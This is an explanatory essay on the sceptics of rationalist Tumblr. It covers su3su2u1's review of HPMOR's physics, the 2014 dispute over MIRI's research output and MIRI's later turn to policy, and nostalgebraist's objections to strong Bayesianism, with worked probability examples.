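# Argumate, nostalgebraist and su3su2u1: the sceptics of rationalist Tumblr

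## What was rationalist Tumblr, and what was argumate's place in it?

Rationalist Tumblr, or "ratblr", was a loose group of Tumblr blogs, most active in the mid-2010s. Some of its writers were readers of LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning well and, increasingly, to the dangers of AI. Others thought LessWrong had gone wrong and argued with those who disagreed. Three pseudonymous bloggers, su3su2u1, nostalgebraist and argumate, became known there as sceptics.

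### LessWrong, Bayes and MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, he stocked it with his essays from Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and Robin Hanson had been the main authors since November 2006, and sorted them into "sequences" to be read in order. *Rat Traps*, an Asterisk essay on the rationalists, calls LessWrong their "common room", where they wrote short treatises on decision theory and tidy taxonomies with titles like "16 Types of Useful Predictions".

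The house theory of reasoning was Bayesian. A Bayesian takes a probability to be a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which a person would bet, and not a frequency in repeated trials; that is the definition in GreaterWrong's *Bayesianism* (GreaterWrong is another way of reading LessWrong's pages). Beliefs then change by Bayes's theorem:

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B)

Here P(A) is the prior, the probability a person gives to a claim A before seeing the evidence B, and P(A|B) is the probability they give it afterwards. Suppose one person in a hundred has an illness, and a test comes back positive for nine in ten people who have it and one in ten who don't. The prior odds of illness are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is healthy, so the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and the chance of illness is still only about 8%. For most questions,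 unlike medical tests, nobody has counted the cases, so the reasoner must supply the prior and also decide which possibilities to consider at all (the hypothesis space).

Yudkowsky also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the danger of superintelligent AI. It feared an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and so very quickly far exceeds human ability. Scott Alexander, a regular LessWrong writer, summarised the argument in *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. In his summary, a few key insights might soon produce computers so much smarter than people that the computers' decisions would determine almost everything about the future. Their goals, he added, would never have been tested on an intelligent system before, and could turn out to be arbitrary or insane from a human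 point of view.

Accounts differ on how MIRI spent its time. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it turned in 2013 from public outreach to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", and Alexander likewise described it as in large part an outreach organisation until about then. Yet MIRI (2025), in an appeal for funds, said its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research. (Since then it has mostly tried to raise the alarm about superintelligence.) The discrepancy matters because su3su2u1's complaint about MIRI was that it had produced so little research.

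The novel in these quarrels is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Yudkowsky's fan fiction in which Harry applies the methods of science to magic. It brought many newcomers to LessWrong from 2010 onwards, and Yudkowsky finished it in March 2015.

### From the forum to Tumblr

By the time the novel ended, the forum had become less active. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned most of his attention to fan fiction and Alexander launched Slate Star Codex. According to LessWrong's page on the rationalist movement, the site's first era wound down in 2014, mainly because Yudkowsky and other top writers had left. People called its scattered members the "diaspora". A team under Oliver Habryka later rebuilt the site as LessWrong 2.0, but that work only got going in 2016 and 2017, and until then the community had no central meeting place.

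Personal blogs only partly replaced LessWrong. Anybody could post on LessWrong, whereas a newcomer to Slate Star Codex could only comment on Alexander's posts. Tumblr was open to everyone, though very noisy. It was already home to fan communities, and a user's chronology on the fan-culture wiki Fanlore describes the early site as user-run and friendly to fandom. It must have felt fairly familiar to people who had found LessWrong through a Harry Potter story.

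In 2014, Alexander tried to map the rationalist community as a fantasy land with cities and coastlines, in Slate Star Codex's *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*. He sized the cities by web traffic or number of followers where he had figures and by "wild guess" where he didn't. Tumblr was too big for him to include everyone, and he admitted that his choices were mostly random and depended on whom he happened to know about.

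Reblogging is central to how Tumblr works. A user copies somebody else's post to their own blog and adds a reply underneath, which shows the whole exchange to their own followers, any of whom can do the same. A reblogged argument therefore keeps reaching new readers, whereas a forum thread stays in one place and people eventually stop visiting it. Because followers see each reply, a user answering an opponent is also performing for friends.

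In October 2014, for example, su3su2u1 saw some Tumblr discussion of effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and time. Su3su2u1 remarked that most of the effective altruists su3su2u1 knew gave their money to MIRI, "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization", which seemed to su3su2u1 like spending money on personal entertainment. Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI once or twice some years before, attributed part of this to "mean-spirited potshots" and answered the rest with three claims: MIRI had drawn attention to its cause, it had produced papers and workshops, and people it had influenced now worked across the technology industry. Su3su2u1 replied that the first was advertising and the second amounted to very few papers. Alexander described their argument over the third as "Dueling Anecdotal Evidence". Two more people then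 joined in on Alexander's side, at which point, he wrote, "it became kind of confusing". He moved the discussion to Slate Star Codex, where he summarised each round in three numbered points.

The exchange did make some progress. By the end, Alexander thought that the dispute depended on the published papers. su3su2u1 had conceded that the joke was snarky and restated it as the claim that MIRI had produced far more well-received fan fiction and blog posts than research, which a patient person could check.

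Su3su2u1 reported having a PhD in physics and a job in machine learning, and criticised both HPMOR and MIRI. Nostalgebraist doubted LessWrong's Bayesian account of reasoning. He later became known for writing about language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. From 2019 to 2023 he ran one called Frank, which was trained on his own writing and answered people's questions on Tumblr, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *on being sort of back and sort of new here*. Argumate also has a reputation as a sceptic, but it is much harder to check.

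### Member, neighbour or opponent?

Ten searches found no post by argumate about AI risk, MIRI, Yudkowsky or LessWrong, and no quotation from one. Tumblr's own pages would not open, so such posts may exist, but argumate's views on these subjects are unknown here. There is better evidence about how the people around argumate decided who belonged, and they were surprisingly generous.

Ozy Frantz, who wrote the blog Thing of Things, looked at Alexander's map in 2014 and noticed that it included nostalgebraist and another critic, Alexander Kruel. Frantz concluded that people clearly didn't have to agree with the rationalist consensus to be rationalists. A commenter called FeepingCreature later quoted an April 2016 Thing of Things post under Slate Star Codex's *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging*. According to the post, if you announced that you hated Yudkowsky, that the Singularity (roughly,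 the intelligence explosion) was the rapture for nerds, and that effective altruism was imperialism, rationalist Tumblr would "conclude that you are a rationalist and trying to be friends". FeepingCreature took this to mean that rationalist blogging was a set of topics rather than a set of opinions.

Both remarks come from Frantz's side, so they count as one source, and the second is at least half a joke. But Alexander said something similar in 2016, in a definition preserved on LessWrong's page about the movement. He rejected several doctrines that might define a rationalist, and briefly proposed that rationalism was the belief that Yudkowsky was "the rightful caliph". He settled on calling the community a tribe of people who had met through LessWrong and who now befriended, worked with and dated one another. By that definition, a person could belong to the community and still think its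 ideas were mostly rubbish.

Bugmaster, another commenter on the *Clarifications* post, found the community less open, and complained that nobody could really count as Rational (with a trademark sign) without also believing in AI risk, effective altruism and possibly cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. A commenter called Murphy replied that some of the harshest coherent arguments against all of those had come from inside the community. The two claims are compatible, because a group can argue fiercely about its favourite conclusions and still find it a bit odd when people reject them.

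People who preferred to stay at the edge were called "adj", meaning adjacent. In *on being sort of back and sort of new here*, the writer, who had loved Frank, reports having been "adj" "since forever" but never "a rat". When Tumblr filled up with talk of AI, the writer remembered concepts learned from the rationalists long before, if only because the rationalists seemed to have been so completely wrong.

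Hostile posts, however many, would not settle whether argumate belonged to rationalist Tumblr, because a blogger there could attack Yudkowsky and MIRI every day and still pass for a member. There is no evidence of whether argumate accepted the label "rationalist", preferred "adjacent" or rejected both. GreaterWrong's *List of blogs from the diaspora and rationalist movement*, last given a large update in May 2017, includes none of the three bloggers, although it lists critics such as Kruel and has a heading for the "Rationalist Adjacent". The omission doesn't show that argumate was considered an outsider, since nostalgebraist, whom Alexander had put on his map three years earlier, is missing too.

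### Horse, mule

Frantz's picture of the place is friendly. A month earlier, in March 2016, Alexander was tired of it. He began Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments* with a scene from the musical *Fiddler on the Roof*. A village lives in peace until somebody mentions an old dispute over whether an animal was a horse or a mule, and then everyone shouts "horse" or "mule" until the chorus drowns them out. The old anger returns at full strength each time, and the argument never gets more sophisticated.

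Alexander thought that rationalist Tumblr had several horses of this kind. Some of its arguments had become so repetitive that he made a joke calendar of them to shame everyone involved, including himself. A few people who replied didn't see the humour and thought the group really ought to be ashamed, and on reflection he agreed.

He traced the trouble to two habits that he otherwise admired. Rationalists expected people to be able to defend their beliefs with evidence, and to look for counterarguments before feeling confident in them. In a community with those habits, it seems virtuous to dredge up an old quarrel and cowardly to stay out of it. He considered a discussion useful if he took part because he wanted to, and interminable if he took part because he felt he had to.

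Alexander gave three reasons why someone might feel forced to argue with strangers on Tumblr. The first is the urge to correct a bad argument against something one cares about, particularly when everybody else seems to believe it. The second is that people are rude. He complained that nobody on Tumblr could just say that AI wasn't a big problem; they had to add that the people who worried about it were "cultish sci-fi dorks" too brainwashed to find out what real scientists thought. Such insults are hard to ignore when they are aimed at one's friends and onlookers are applauding. The third is that something may be at stake. Alexander believed that some groups deliberately try to turn their opponents into laughingstocks, whose views no respectable person will entertain, and that somebody in that position can either fight back or spend a lot of effort hiding what they think.

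People argue badly under this kind of compulsion. Alexander said he became less willing to change his mind or admit a complication, since that would defeat the purpose. He said he also became more hostile, because by then he was trying to make the other side's behaviour unpleasant for them. His opponents, and bystanders who agreed with them, then felt forced to answer him.

Alexander was an insider who had been a target himself, and his account should be read with that in mind. He doesn't name argumate or any other blogger, and "nobody on Tumblr" is an exaggeration. The MIRI exchange of 2014 only partly fits his description. It opened with a jibe, which probably helped it get an answer; a mild remark that MIRI had published rather few papers might well have been ignored. But the two sides then spent several rounds working out what they disagreed about, which the villagers did not do.

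Alexander's first remedy was to block people who start fights on purpose. He also asked for patience between newcomers, who have not heard the arguments before, and old hands, who have heard them too often. His example was a well-meaning stranger who explains that a superintelligent AI would be clever enough to see that paper clips are silly and compassion is better. (The paper clips come from a stock thought experiment about an AI with a pointless goal.) Alexander wanted to reply that somebody had surely raised this in fifty years of thinking about machine ethics, and that a search would find the answer. He recognised this as the "read the Sequences" reply that so many people found annoying. Most of all, he wanted people to understand that nobody has to defend their beliefs on demand, and that staying silent does not make someone a brainwashed cultist. He was moving his own debates to email,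 where there is no audience, and to books and long blog posts.

The essay drew some 600 comments. The first pointed out that if nobody has to answer on demand, anyone can refuse to engage until the critic has read a hundred-page document. Somebody replied that this is called academia and works far better than almost everything else. Another commenter had written an introduction to high-frequency trading, and had since seen informed people link to it whenever the usual misconceptions came up. The same thing happened in physics, mathematics and economics. Linking to a complete rebuttal is much more satisfying than saying that one exists, so when the members of a group keep saying that they dealt with all this long ago but never produce the link, the most likely explanation is that there isn't much to link to.

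That is a Bayesian argument. People with a good answer usually link to it, so a missing link should lower one's opinion of the answer. How much depends on how often people with good answers withhold them anyway. A commenter called Nicholas gave one reason they might: in the 2000s, trolls with fake accounts so often opened with "I'm new, please explain" that experienced users learned to treat it as a sign of trolling. Weariness, Alexander's own excuse, is another. Neither reason does much for the honest newcomer, who can't tell a tired expert from a bluffing one. Yrro, who had been that newcomer, described reading the recommended article, still disagreeing for the same reasons, searching for a rebuttal and finding nothing new. Yrro suggested that somebody compile an index of the arguments on both sides.

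## What did su3su2u1 object to in HPMOR and MIRI, and was it fair?

Su3su2u1 gave Yudkowsky's novel 1.5 stars out of 5 in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*. The Tumblr blog is gone, but the review survives in an archive. It consists of notes on individual chapters and a general verdict, which su3su2u1 wrote while drinking from a bottle of Scotch opened when the novelist Terry Pratchett died. Su3su2u1 called the hero "Hariezer", a blend of Harry and Eliezer, and kept using the name after admitting that the joke wasn't very clever.

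### One and a half stars

Su3su2u1 did find the action scenes fast and fun, Yudkowsky well read, and some of the changes to J. K. Rowling's plot clever. For example, wizards in HPMOR cannot write down powerful spells, so Slytherin, one of the school's founders, leaves a basilisk in the Chamber of Secrets to pass on what he knew. A prophecy that the Dark Lord will "mark" Harry comes true when Voldemort, disguised as a teacher, gives Harry the same grade that Voldemort once received.

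The most serious complaint is that HPMOR is meant to show readers how to think scientifically, yet su3su2u1 thought almost all of its explicit science was wrong. A reader who trusted Harry would pick up dozens of mistakes, though one who looked up every reference would learn a lot. Harry says, for example, that other countries failed to help Britain against Voldemort because of the bystander effect (people are less likely to help when others are present). Su3su2u1 doubted that a finding about individuals applies to countries. Some of the errors may be deliberate, since Harry is eleven, but then the reader can't know which of his lectures to believe. "Almost all" is probably too harsh, since su3su2u1 praised Harry's account of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of blaming people's characters for what their circumstances made them do, in the chapter notes.

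Su3su2u1 also disliked how Harry gets his answers. Harry looks at something, thinks very hard and then knows, without testing his idea, which su3su2u1 called "Aristotelian science". The habit is especially risky in a world with magic because, as nostalgebraist had pointed out, a prior formed without magic is worthless there. Su3su2u1 was criticising how Harry solves most of his problems, although he and Hermione do run experiments on spells early in the book. Su3su2u1 also complained that Harry later forgets this research and drifts through other people's plots.

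At the wizards' bank, Harry learns that the bank will turn silver into coins for a fee of about 5%. He realises that he could buy silver with gold in the ordinary world, have it coined, swap the silver coins for gold ones and repeat, gaining gold each time. Su3su2u1 enjoyed this sort of detail but found the victory lazy, because Yudkowsky had made the wizards foolish so that Harry could explain why they were. If the goblins who run the bank had instead conjured money in and out of existence to hold the exchange rate steady, Harry would have had something to work out.

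The objection to the foolish wizards is part of a broader complaint that the book values only intelligence and that its characters use it mainly to manipulate each other. Harry dismisses Ron as useless, and Hagrid gets little attention. Harry even divides people into real ones and "NPCs", the computer-controlled characters in a game.

Finally, su3su2u1 was bored because setbacks in the story don't last. McGonagall locks Harry's time-turner because he uses it for such small problems, but he then finds another student who will send messages back in time for a small fee. A series of mock battles continues even after a teacher awards the prize. Harry falls into debt to Lucius Malfoy and does nothing about it before Hermione's death cancels it, and Voldemort later brings her back to life. The review does include one counterexample. At the end, Harry wants to share the secrets of magic, but a vow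 he has taken prevents him.

### The cat

Anyone who knows some physics can check HPMOR's science, whereas boredom is a matter of taste. Su3su2u1's main example comes from chapter 2, where McGonagall visits Harry's parents to prove that magic exists. Harry stays calm when she levitates his father, but when she turns into a cat, he protests that she has violated conservation of energy, that this law follows from "the form of the quantum Hamiltonian", and that rejecting it "destroys unitarity and then you get FTL signalling!" The Hamiltonian is the mathematical object that represents a system's energy and determines how the system changes. Unitarity means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes keep adding up to 1. FTL means "faster than light".

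Su3su2u1 first pointed out that the levitation had already broken the law. If a wizard levitates the water below the Hoover Dam back to the top, the turbines can run for ever. Shape-changing works just as well. Hang two carts from a rope over a pulley, with an elephant in the upper cart and a man in the lower one. The elephant sinks and pulls the man up. At the bottom the elephant turns into a man, at the top the man turns into an elephant, and the whole thing starts again. With an elephant of 5,000 kg, a man of 80 kg and a drop of 10 metres, each round releases

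(5,000 − 80) × 9.8 × 10 ≈ 480,000 joules

which would bring nearly a litre and a half of cold water to the boil. Both machines assume that the spells cost less energy than the machine yields. If magic drew on some hidden store of energy, neither would break the law.

Harry has some reason to object more to the cat, because it is much harder to imagine where the energy went. Lifting a man by a metre takes about 700 joules, but a woman who becomes a small cat loses perhaps 55 kg, which by E = mc² is about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, the energy of more than a thousand megatons of TNT.

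Su3su2u1's second point was about where conservation of energy comes from. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that it follows from the laws of physics being the same at all times. If gravity were weaker on Tuesdays, you could lift a weight on Tuesday using less energy than it would release when you dropped it on Wednesday. The elephant machine gains energy in the same way, except that the weight changes instead of gravity.

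Unitarity is a separate matter. A quantum state ψ changes according to Schrödinger's equation:

iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

Probabilities keep adding up to 1 as long as the Hamiltonian H is "Hermitian", a condition which also guarantees that measured energies are real numbers. The average energy changes at the rate

d⟨H⟩/dt = ⟨∂H/∂t⟩

and this is zero if H stays the same over time. But H can be Hermitian at every moment and still change from one moment to the next. That is how physicists describe an atom in an oscillating magnetic field: the atom gains and loses energy, and the probabilities still add up to 1. So su3su2u1 was right that you can give up conservation of energy and keep unitarity, and Harry's argument fails at that step.

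Two of the other corrections go too far. Su3su2u1 wrote that the deep physics of energy conservation is thermodynamics, not quantum mechanics, but in quantum mechanics a Hamiltonian that doesn't change over time implies conservation of energy, which is roughly what Harry says. Su3su2u1 also thought that faster-than-light signalling had little to do with the matter, but Harry's last step, from non-unitary physics to faster-than-light signalling, is sound. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles that will both read 0 or both read 1, with even odds. If Alice does something non-unitary to hers that halves the amplitude for 1 (the number whose square gives the probability), the odds of 0 against 1 become 4 to 1, and Bob's chance of reading 0 rises from 50% to 80%. With enough pairs, he could tell at once, from any distance, whether she had done it.

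Someone defending the passage could also argue that Harry thinks we would be rejecting the Hamiltonian itself, which could mean losing unitarity. This reading makes most of the physics right, though it isn't the natural one. A reader who doesn't already know what a Hamiltonian is will still learn nothing from the speech.

The speech reminded su3su2u1 of undergraduates who were doing badly in basic mechanics and came to explain why string theory was wrong. Readers have to take su3su2u1's word for both the teaching experience and the physics doctorate, and the archive's owner mentions a controversy over who su3su2u1 was. A commenter on Slate Star Codex explained that the pseudonym refers to SU(3)×SU(2)×U(1), the symmetry group of the standard model of particle physics. That suggests an interest in physics but doesn't prove a degree. The argument about unitarity, however, doesn't depend on who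 made it.

### Six papers

In the same notes on chapter 2, su3su2u1 turned to HPMOR commenters who seemed ready to give money to MIRI. Wanting to talk them out of it, su3su2u1 wrote that in more than a decade MIRI had published fewer peer-reviewed papers than the average physics student does in graduate school.

The figures behind this appear in the October 2014 argument with Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. Using MIRI's own website, su3su2u1 counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the 14 years since the institute began, and said most physics students individually publish that much in about half the time. The count was easy to repeat, but the comparison is less reliable, because physics papers often have many authors and computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the 13 presentations may deserve more credit. Still, 19 items in 14 years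 is very few for a research institute, and Alexander didn't claim otherwise.

Alexander pointed instead to MIRI's influence. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were talking about the danger of AI, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which drew on MIRI's ideas, was a bestseller. Su3su2u1 replied that famous supporters prove little, and gave the example of BlackLight Power, which had raised nearly $100 million although its founder thought he could get energy by burning water. Alexander answered that specialists took MIRI seriously too. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has three pages on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race, and cites Yudkowsky. Su3su2u1 responded that being friendly towards MIRI was not the same as working with it, and that if Russell wanted to help, he should write a good paper with Yudkowsky.

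Alexander and his allies then argued that people shouldn't have expected papers from MIRI, since it had mostly done outreach until 2013. They compared it to Al Gore's campaign on global warming, which nobody would judge by its journal articles. Su3su2u1 disagreed, and remembered hearing talks well before 2013 in which MIRI called Friendly AI research its primary purpose.

We have only su3su2u1's word for the talks, but the institute's tax forms are consistent with that account. According to Timelines, the institute's stated mission from 2000 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2010 to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and support research. Yudkowsky then undercut his defenders by writing in the comments on Slate Star Codex that MIRI had never thought outreach was its primary job, which had always been to solve the technical problem. Alexander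 asked whether this meant that MIRI had been trying for more than ten years and getting nowhere. Yudkowsky replied that there had been plenty of progress, but that a new field needs a lot of progress before anyone can publish a clear research agenda, and until then people have to explain things in person at a whiteboard.

A later account partly supports Alexander. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes that the organisation's main focus from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities, including the rationalist one. So MIRI probably did spend those years largely on outreach, while telling people that it existed to do research. That explains the missing papers, but it would not have reassured donors who thought they were paying for research.

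There were other explanations for how little MIRI published. Much of its work was about strategy, such as when to expect advanced AI, and Alexander joked that it had nowhere to publish because there was no "Journal Of What Would Happen If There Was An Intelligence Explosion". A MIRI employee said that they were short of staff and would love to hire a writer to turn researchers' results into publishable papers. Others thought that counting papers leads academics who need publications to chase those and neglect real progress. Alexander sympathised, because he was trying to do a study that needed about two hours of work and weeks of forms.

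The idea of hiring a writer alarmed the mathematicians in the comments. One of them, Jadagul, said that a surprising number of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document, so a result shouldn't count until someone has written it up properly. Another commenter, Douglas Knight, disagreed, saying that outsiders find most of the errors later. Jadagul also pointed out that MIRI had a special reason to be careful. It wanted theorems about safe AI because it didn't trust anybody's intuition that a design would work, and an unwritten proof also relies on intuition.

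Su3su2u1 thought the complaint about chasing publications missed the point, because the purpose of outreach was to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, and citations show directly which researchers are using them. Hawking's support mattered only if it led to that, so su3su2u1 asked, "why should I measure the means when I can directly measure the ends?" Su3su2u1 also claimed to have written a physics paper with more citations than all of MIRI's journal papers together. Nobody can check this without knowing who su3su2u1 was, but MIRI's low citation counts were public.

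This is a good argument against celebrity endorsements, but citations are a worse measure than su3su2u1 assumed. A researcher who starts to worry about AI, and perhaps changes what they work on, may never cite MIRI. Citations also take time to accumulate, so if MIRI really had turned to mathematics in 2013, few could have appeared by October 2014. Su3su2u1 partly allowed for this, suspecting that Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had noticed the problem and was fixing it, but saw no reason to donate until Muehlhauser had succeeded.

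Alexander ended with two models. In the optimistic one, MIRI has already won public interest and may have made mathematical progress that it hasn't published. Papers would help it make more progress, but it is doing reasonably well without them. In the pessimistic one, papers and citations are the only route to reliable mathematics, support from researchers and eventually a good outcome, and MIRI has failed to take it.

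### After 2014

MIRI did publish more, including *Logical Induction* (2016), which gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Specialists also began to examine its work. Su3su2u1 had quoted Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thought MIRI published little for its size. By 2016 Karnofsky ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which arranged a review of five of the results MIRI considered its best from 2015 and 2016. According to Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), four internal advisers and eight outside reviewers took part.

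MIRI (2016) itself reported that the reviews, by seven computer science professors and a graduate student, were "generally negative". The reviewers thought two of the papers were unimportant and the line of research was unlikely to lead anywhere. Open Philanthropy itself thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced the reviewed work in one to three years, a comparison very close to su3su2u1's. It gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and a year later it recommended another $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*). The reviewers shared much of su3su2u1's low opinion of the research, but a careful donor who had read their reviews still thought MIRI worth funding.

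MIRI then tried an approach that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who by then led the institute, wrote that this had "largely failed". Bourgon quotes him in explaining why MIRI now puts policy and communications before research. MIRI had come to think that nobody was likely to solve the technical problem in time. Bourgon also thought that ChatGPT had made the public and politicians more willing to listen.

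By then MIRI had given up on su3su2u1's measure of success. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, and its main audience was policymakers. MIRI didn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts or think it needed to, though it still wanted technical audiences to hold it to a high standard. In the comments, one critic used a different measure from su3su2u1's, complaining that in 20 years MIRI had made no major prediction about AI that events had confirmed. A defender replied that we can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months, but another commenter pointed out that climate scientists also make predictions for 2040.

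The campaign's main product was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI says that it reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list, that journalists were divided over it, and that members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. The 2025 fundraiser brought in about $1.8 million of the $6 million MIRI had hoped for. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million early in 2026. In autumn 2026 MIRI was still publishing policy memos and had started an AI news channel.

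In 2014 su3su2u1 would have called all this advertising. But some of the researchers whose attention su3su2u1 thought mattered did start to take notice. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, endorsed the book, and he and Geoffrey Hinton had already warned publicly about the danger in 2023. It is hard to say how much of this was MIRI's doing. Bourgon thought that Hinton's and Bengio's statements had been pivotal in changing opinion, and ChatGPT must have helped. The pessimistic model was about right on MIRI's research, but its assumption that experts would take the danger seriously only after many well-cited papers was hasty.

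The last person su3su2u1 cited for support in 2014 was Paul Christiano, an author of one of the MIRI results that Alexander had praised. In a statement that su3su2u1 quoted on Slate Star Codex, Christiano thought it very unlikely that AI would leap suddenly and unexpectedly to superhuman ability, and doubted that MIRI was much better prepared for the technical difficulties than future mainstream AI researchers would be. In November 2026 Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *"Sock puppets": the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (2026). Anyone who took the earlier statement as a reason not to worry about AI should take the later one at least as seriously. The later statement has no bearing on how much research MIRI had produced by 2014, or on whether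 a donor should have paid for more.

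## What did nostalgebraist find wrong with LessWrong's account of reasoning?

When McGonagall levitates Harry's father in HPMOR, Harry finds it an anticlimax "to update on an event of infinitesimal probability". He then keeps reasoning much as before. This prompted nostalgebraist's remark about worthless priors, which su3su2u1 repeated in the review. Harry's snap conclusions should usually be wrong, because he draws them from a prior that didn't account for magic, yet they keep turning out right.

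Harry had never needed to ask how likely anything would be if magic existed. Learning that it does should upset his beliefs about locked doors, eyewitnesses and death, and he can't get replacements from Bayes's theorem. Calling his old beliefs "worthless" is a bit strong, since some presumably still hold, such as that dropped plates fall, but he can't tell in advance which ones.

### The ideal reasoner

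Bayes's theorem divides by the overall probability of the evidence E. For a list of hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, that is

P(E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + P(E|H₂)P(H₂) + …

The sum has to cover every possibility, and an ideal Bayesian has a probability for each. People can't do that, but on LessWrong's view, the closer they come, the better they reason. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky writes that ordinary science lets researchers choose among untested hypotheses, whereas Bayesianism allows only the "exactly right probability estimate", regardless of their whims.

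Two mathematical arguments support the ideal, though neither determines the prior. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of none. You should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns exactly £1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. Cox's theorem derives the same rules without using bets. It assumes that degrees of belief are numbers and that they fit together consistently (for example, that your belief in "A and B" depends only on your belief in B and your belief in A given B). Any system that meets these conditions is probability theory, perhaps on a different scale.

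The Bayesian ideal has plenty of support outside LessWrong. The philosopher John Norton (2011) described Bayesian confirmation theory as the leading account of induction in the philosophy of science, though he warned that its success was recent in a subject 350 years old.

In a long Tumblr essay in June 2017, nostalgebraist distinguished "weak" Bayesianism, the view that the mathematics is a powerful set of tools, from "strong" Bayesianism, the view that it is the single correct way to do science and that anybody who reasons well is using it, knowingly or not. He thought the weak view might well be true, but he considered the strong view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, dead wrong. Some LessWrong readers called the strong view a straw man, and one said they had never met anybody who tried to apply Bayes to every problem. Another LessWrong user later admitted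 having done that for a while and feeling bad when it didn't work.

### California in 2100

The essay's first objection concerns logical connections that a reasoner knows about but hasn't considered. An example came from Jadagul, the mathematician who had warned Alexander's readers about unwritten proofs. Someone asked how likely it is that California will be a US state in 2100, and separately how likely it is that the US will exist then, might answer 98% both times. But California can't be a US state unless there is a US, and the US could survive without California, so the second answer should be higher. Everyone knows this, but they may not think of it when they answer.

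Ideal Bayesians never make this mistake, because they have every hypothesis laid out together with its relations to all the others. For n yes-or-no statements, that means considering 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 statements give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People instead consult a rough sense of plausibility when asked. Nostalgebraist described finding one event "very likely", a second "pretty likely", and both together also "pretty likely". There is nothing wrong with these as feelings, but if "pretty likely" means 80%, the second event has the same probability as both together, which leaves zero for the second happening without the first. He could correct that, but he knew so many logical facts that he expected to keep finding similar errors. He therefore doubted that his stated probabilities even roughly reflected his beliefs.

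A LessWrong reader answered with a calculation. The reader first assigned a 98% probability to each of two claims, that California is a US state and that the US exists, and treated them as independent. Because the first claim implies the second, the reader then removed the impossible case in which California is a US state and there is no US (0.98 × 0.02, or 1.96%) and rescaled the rest. This lowers the probability of the first claim to 97.96% and raises that of the second to 99.96%, so the US's existence is correctly rated as more probable.

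Nostalgebraist agreed that this was possible, and wrote a program to try it on longer chains in which each statement implies the next. If every statement starts at a probability of 70%, the last one rises to 95% in a chain of three, 99% in a chain of five and 99.988% in a chain of ten. Even if they start at 50%, the last of ten rises to 10/11, about 91%. Such chains are easy to make. For example, if the US has fifty states in 2100, it has at least forty-nine, so it has at least forty-eight, and so on. The reasoner becomes almost certain of the last statement without learning anything about the US.

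The reader replied that a sensible Bayesian would allow for the possibility that somebody had picked the statements to mislead. Nostalgebraist thought an unlucky run of honest observations could be just as misleading. His better point was that the calculation starts by treating the claims as independent, which looks neutral but gives a probability of 1.96% to a case that anybody would rule out on reading it. The defence shows how to make the numbers consistent but gives very little reason to believe them.

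### The hypothesis nobody listed

The essay then turned to new ideas. Bayes's theorem can only move probability around among the hypotheses on the list. As an illustration, suppose a reasoner considers two hypotheses equally likely at first. The same result then comes up ten times. The first hypothesis gave it a probability of 0.2 each time and the second 0.1, so the odds are now

(0.2 / 0.1)¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

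in favour of the first. But the true hypothesis, which the reasoner never thought of, gave each result a probability of 0.9. It explains the data about 3.4 million times better than the one the reasoner is now 99.9% sure of.

Nostalgebraist compared Bayesian updating to natural selection, and the mathematics is the same. In each generation, you multiply every variant's share of the population by its fitness, then rescale so that the shares add up to 1. Selection can make a variant common, but only mutation can produce a new one.

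Bayesians can reply by reserving some probability for "something else". If it starts the example at 1% and assigns each result a probability of 0.5, then after ten results it leads the better of the two listed hypotheses by about 190 to 1, and the reasoner knows to think again. But the 0.5 is invented, since nobody can calculate how likely a result would be under a hypothesis they haven't thought of. If it is 0.1 instead, "something else" falls further behind with each result. The reserve is still useful because it can stop a reasoner from becoming certain of a false hypothesis, but somebody has to come up with the true one by other means.

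Non-Bayesian statistics has much the same limitation. A test of the first hypothesis alone would reject it, because ten such results in a row had only a one in ten million chance, but would not show what to believe afterwards.

### Where priors come from

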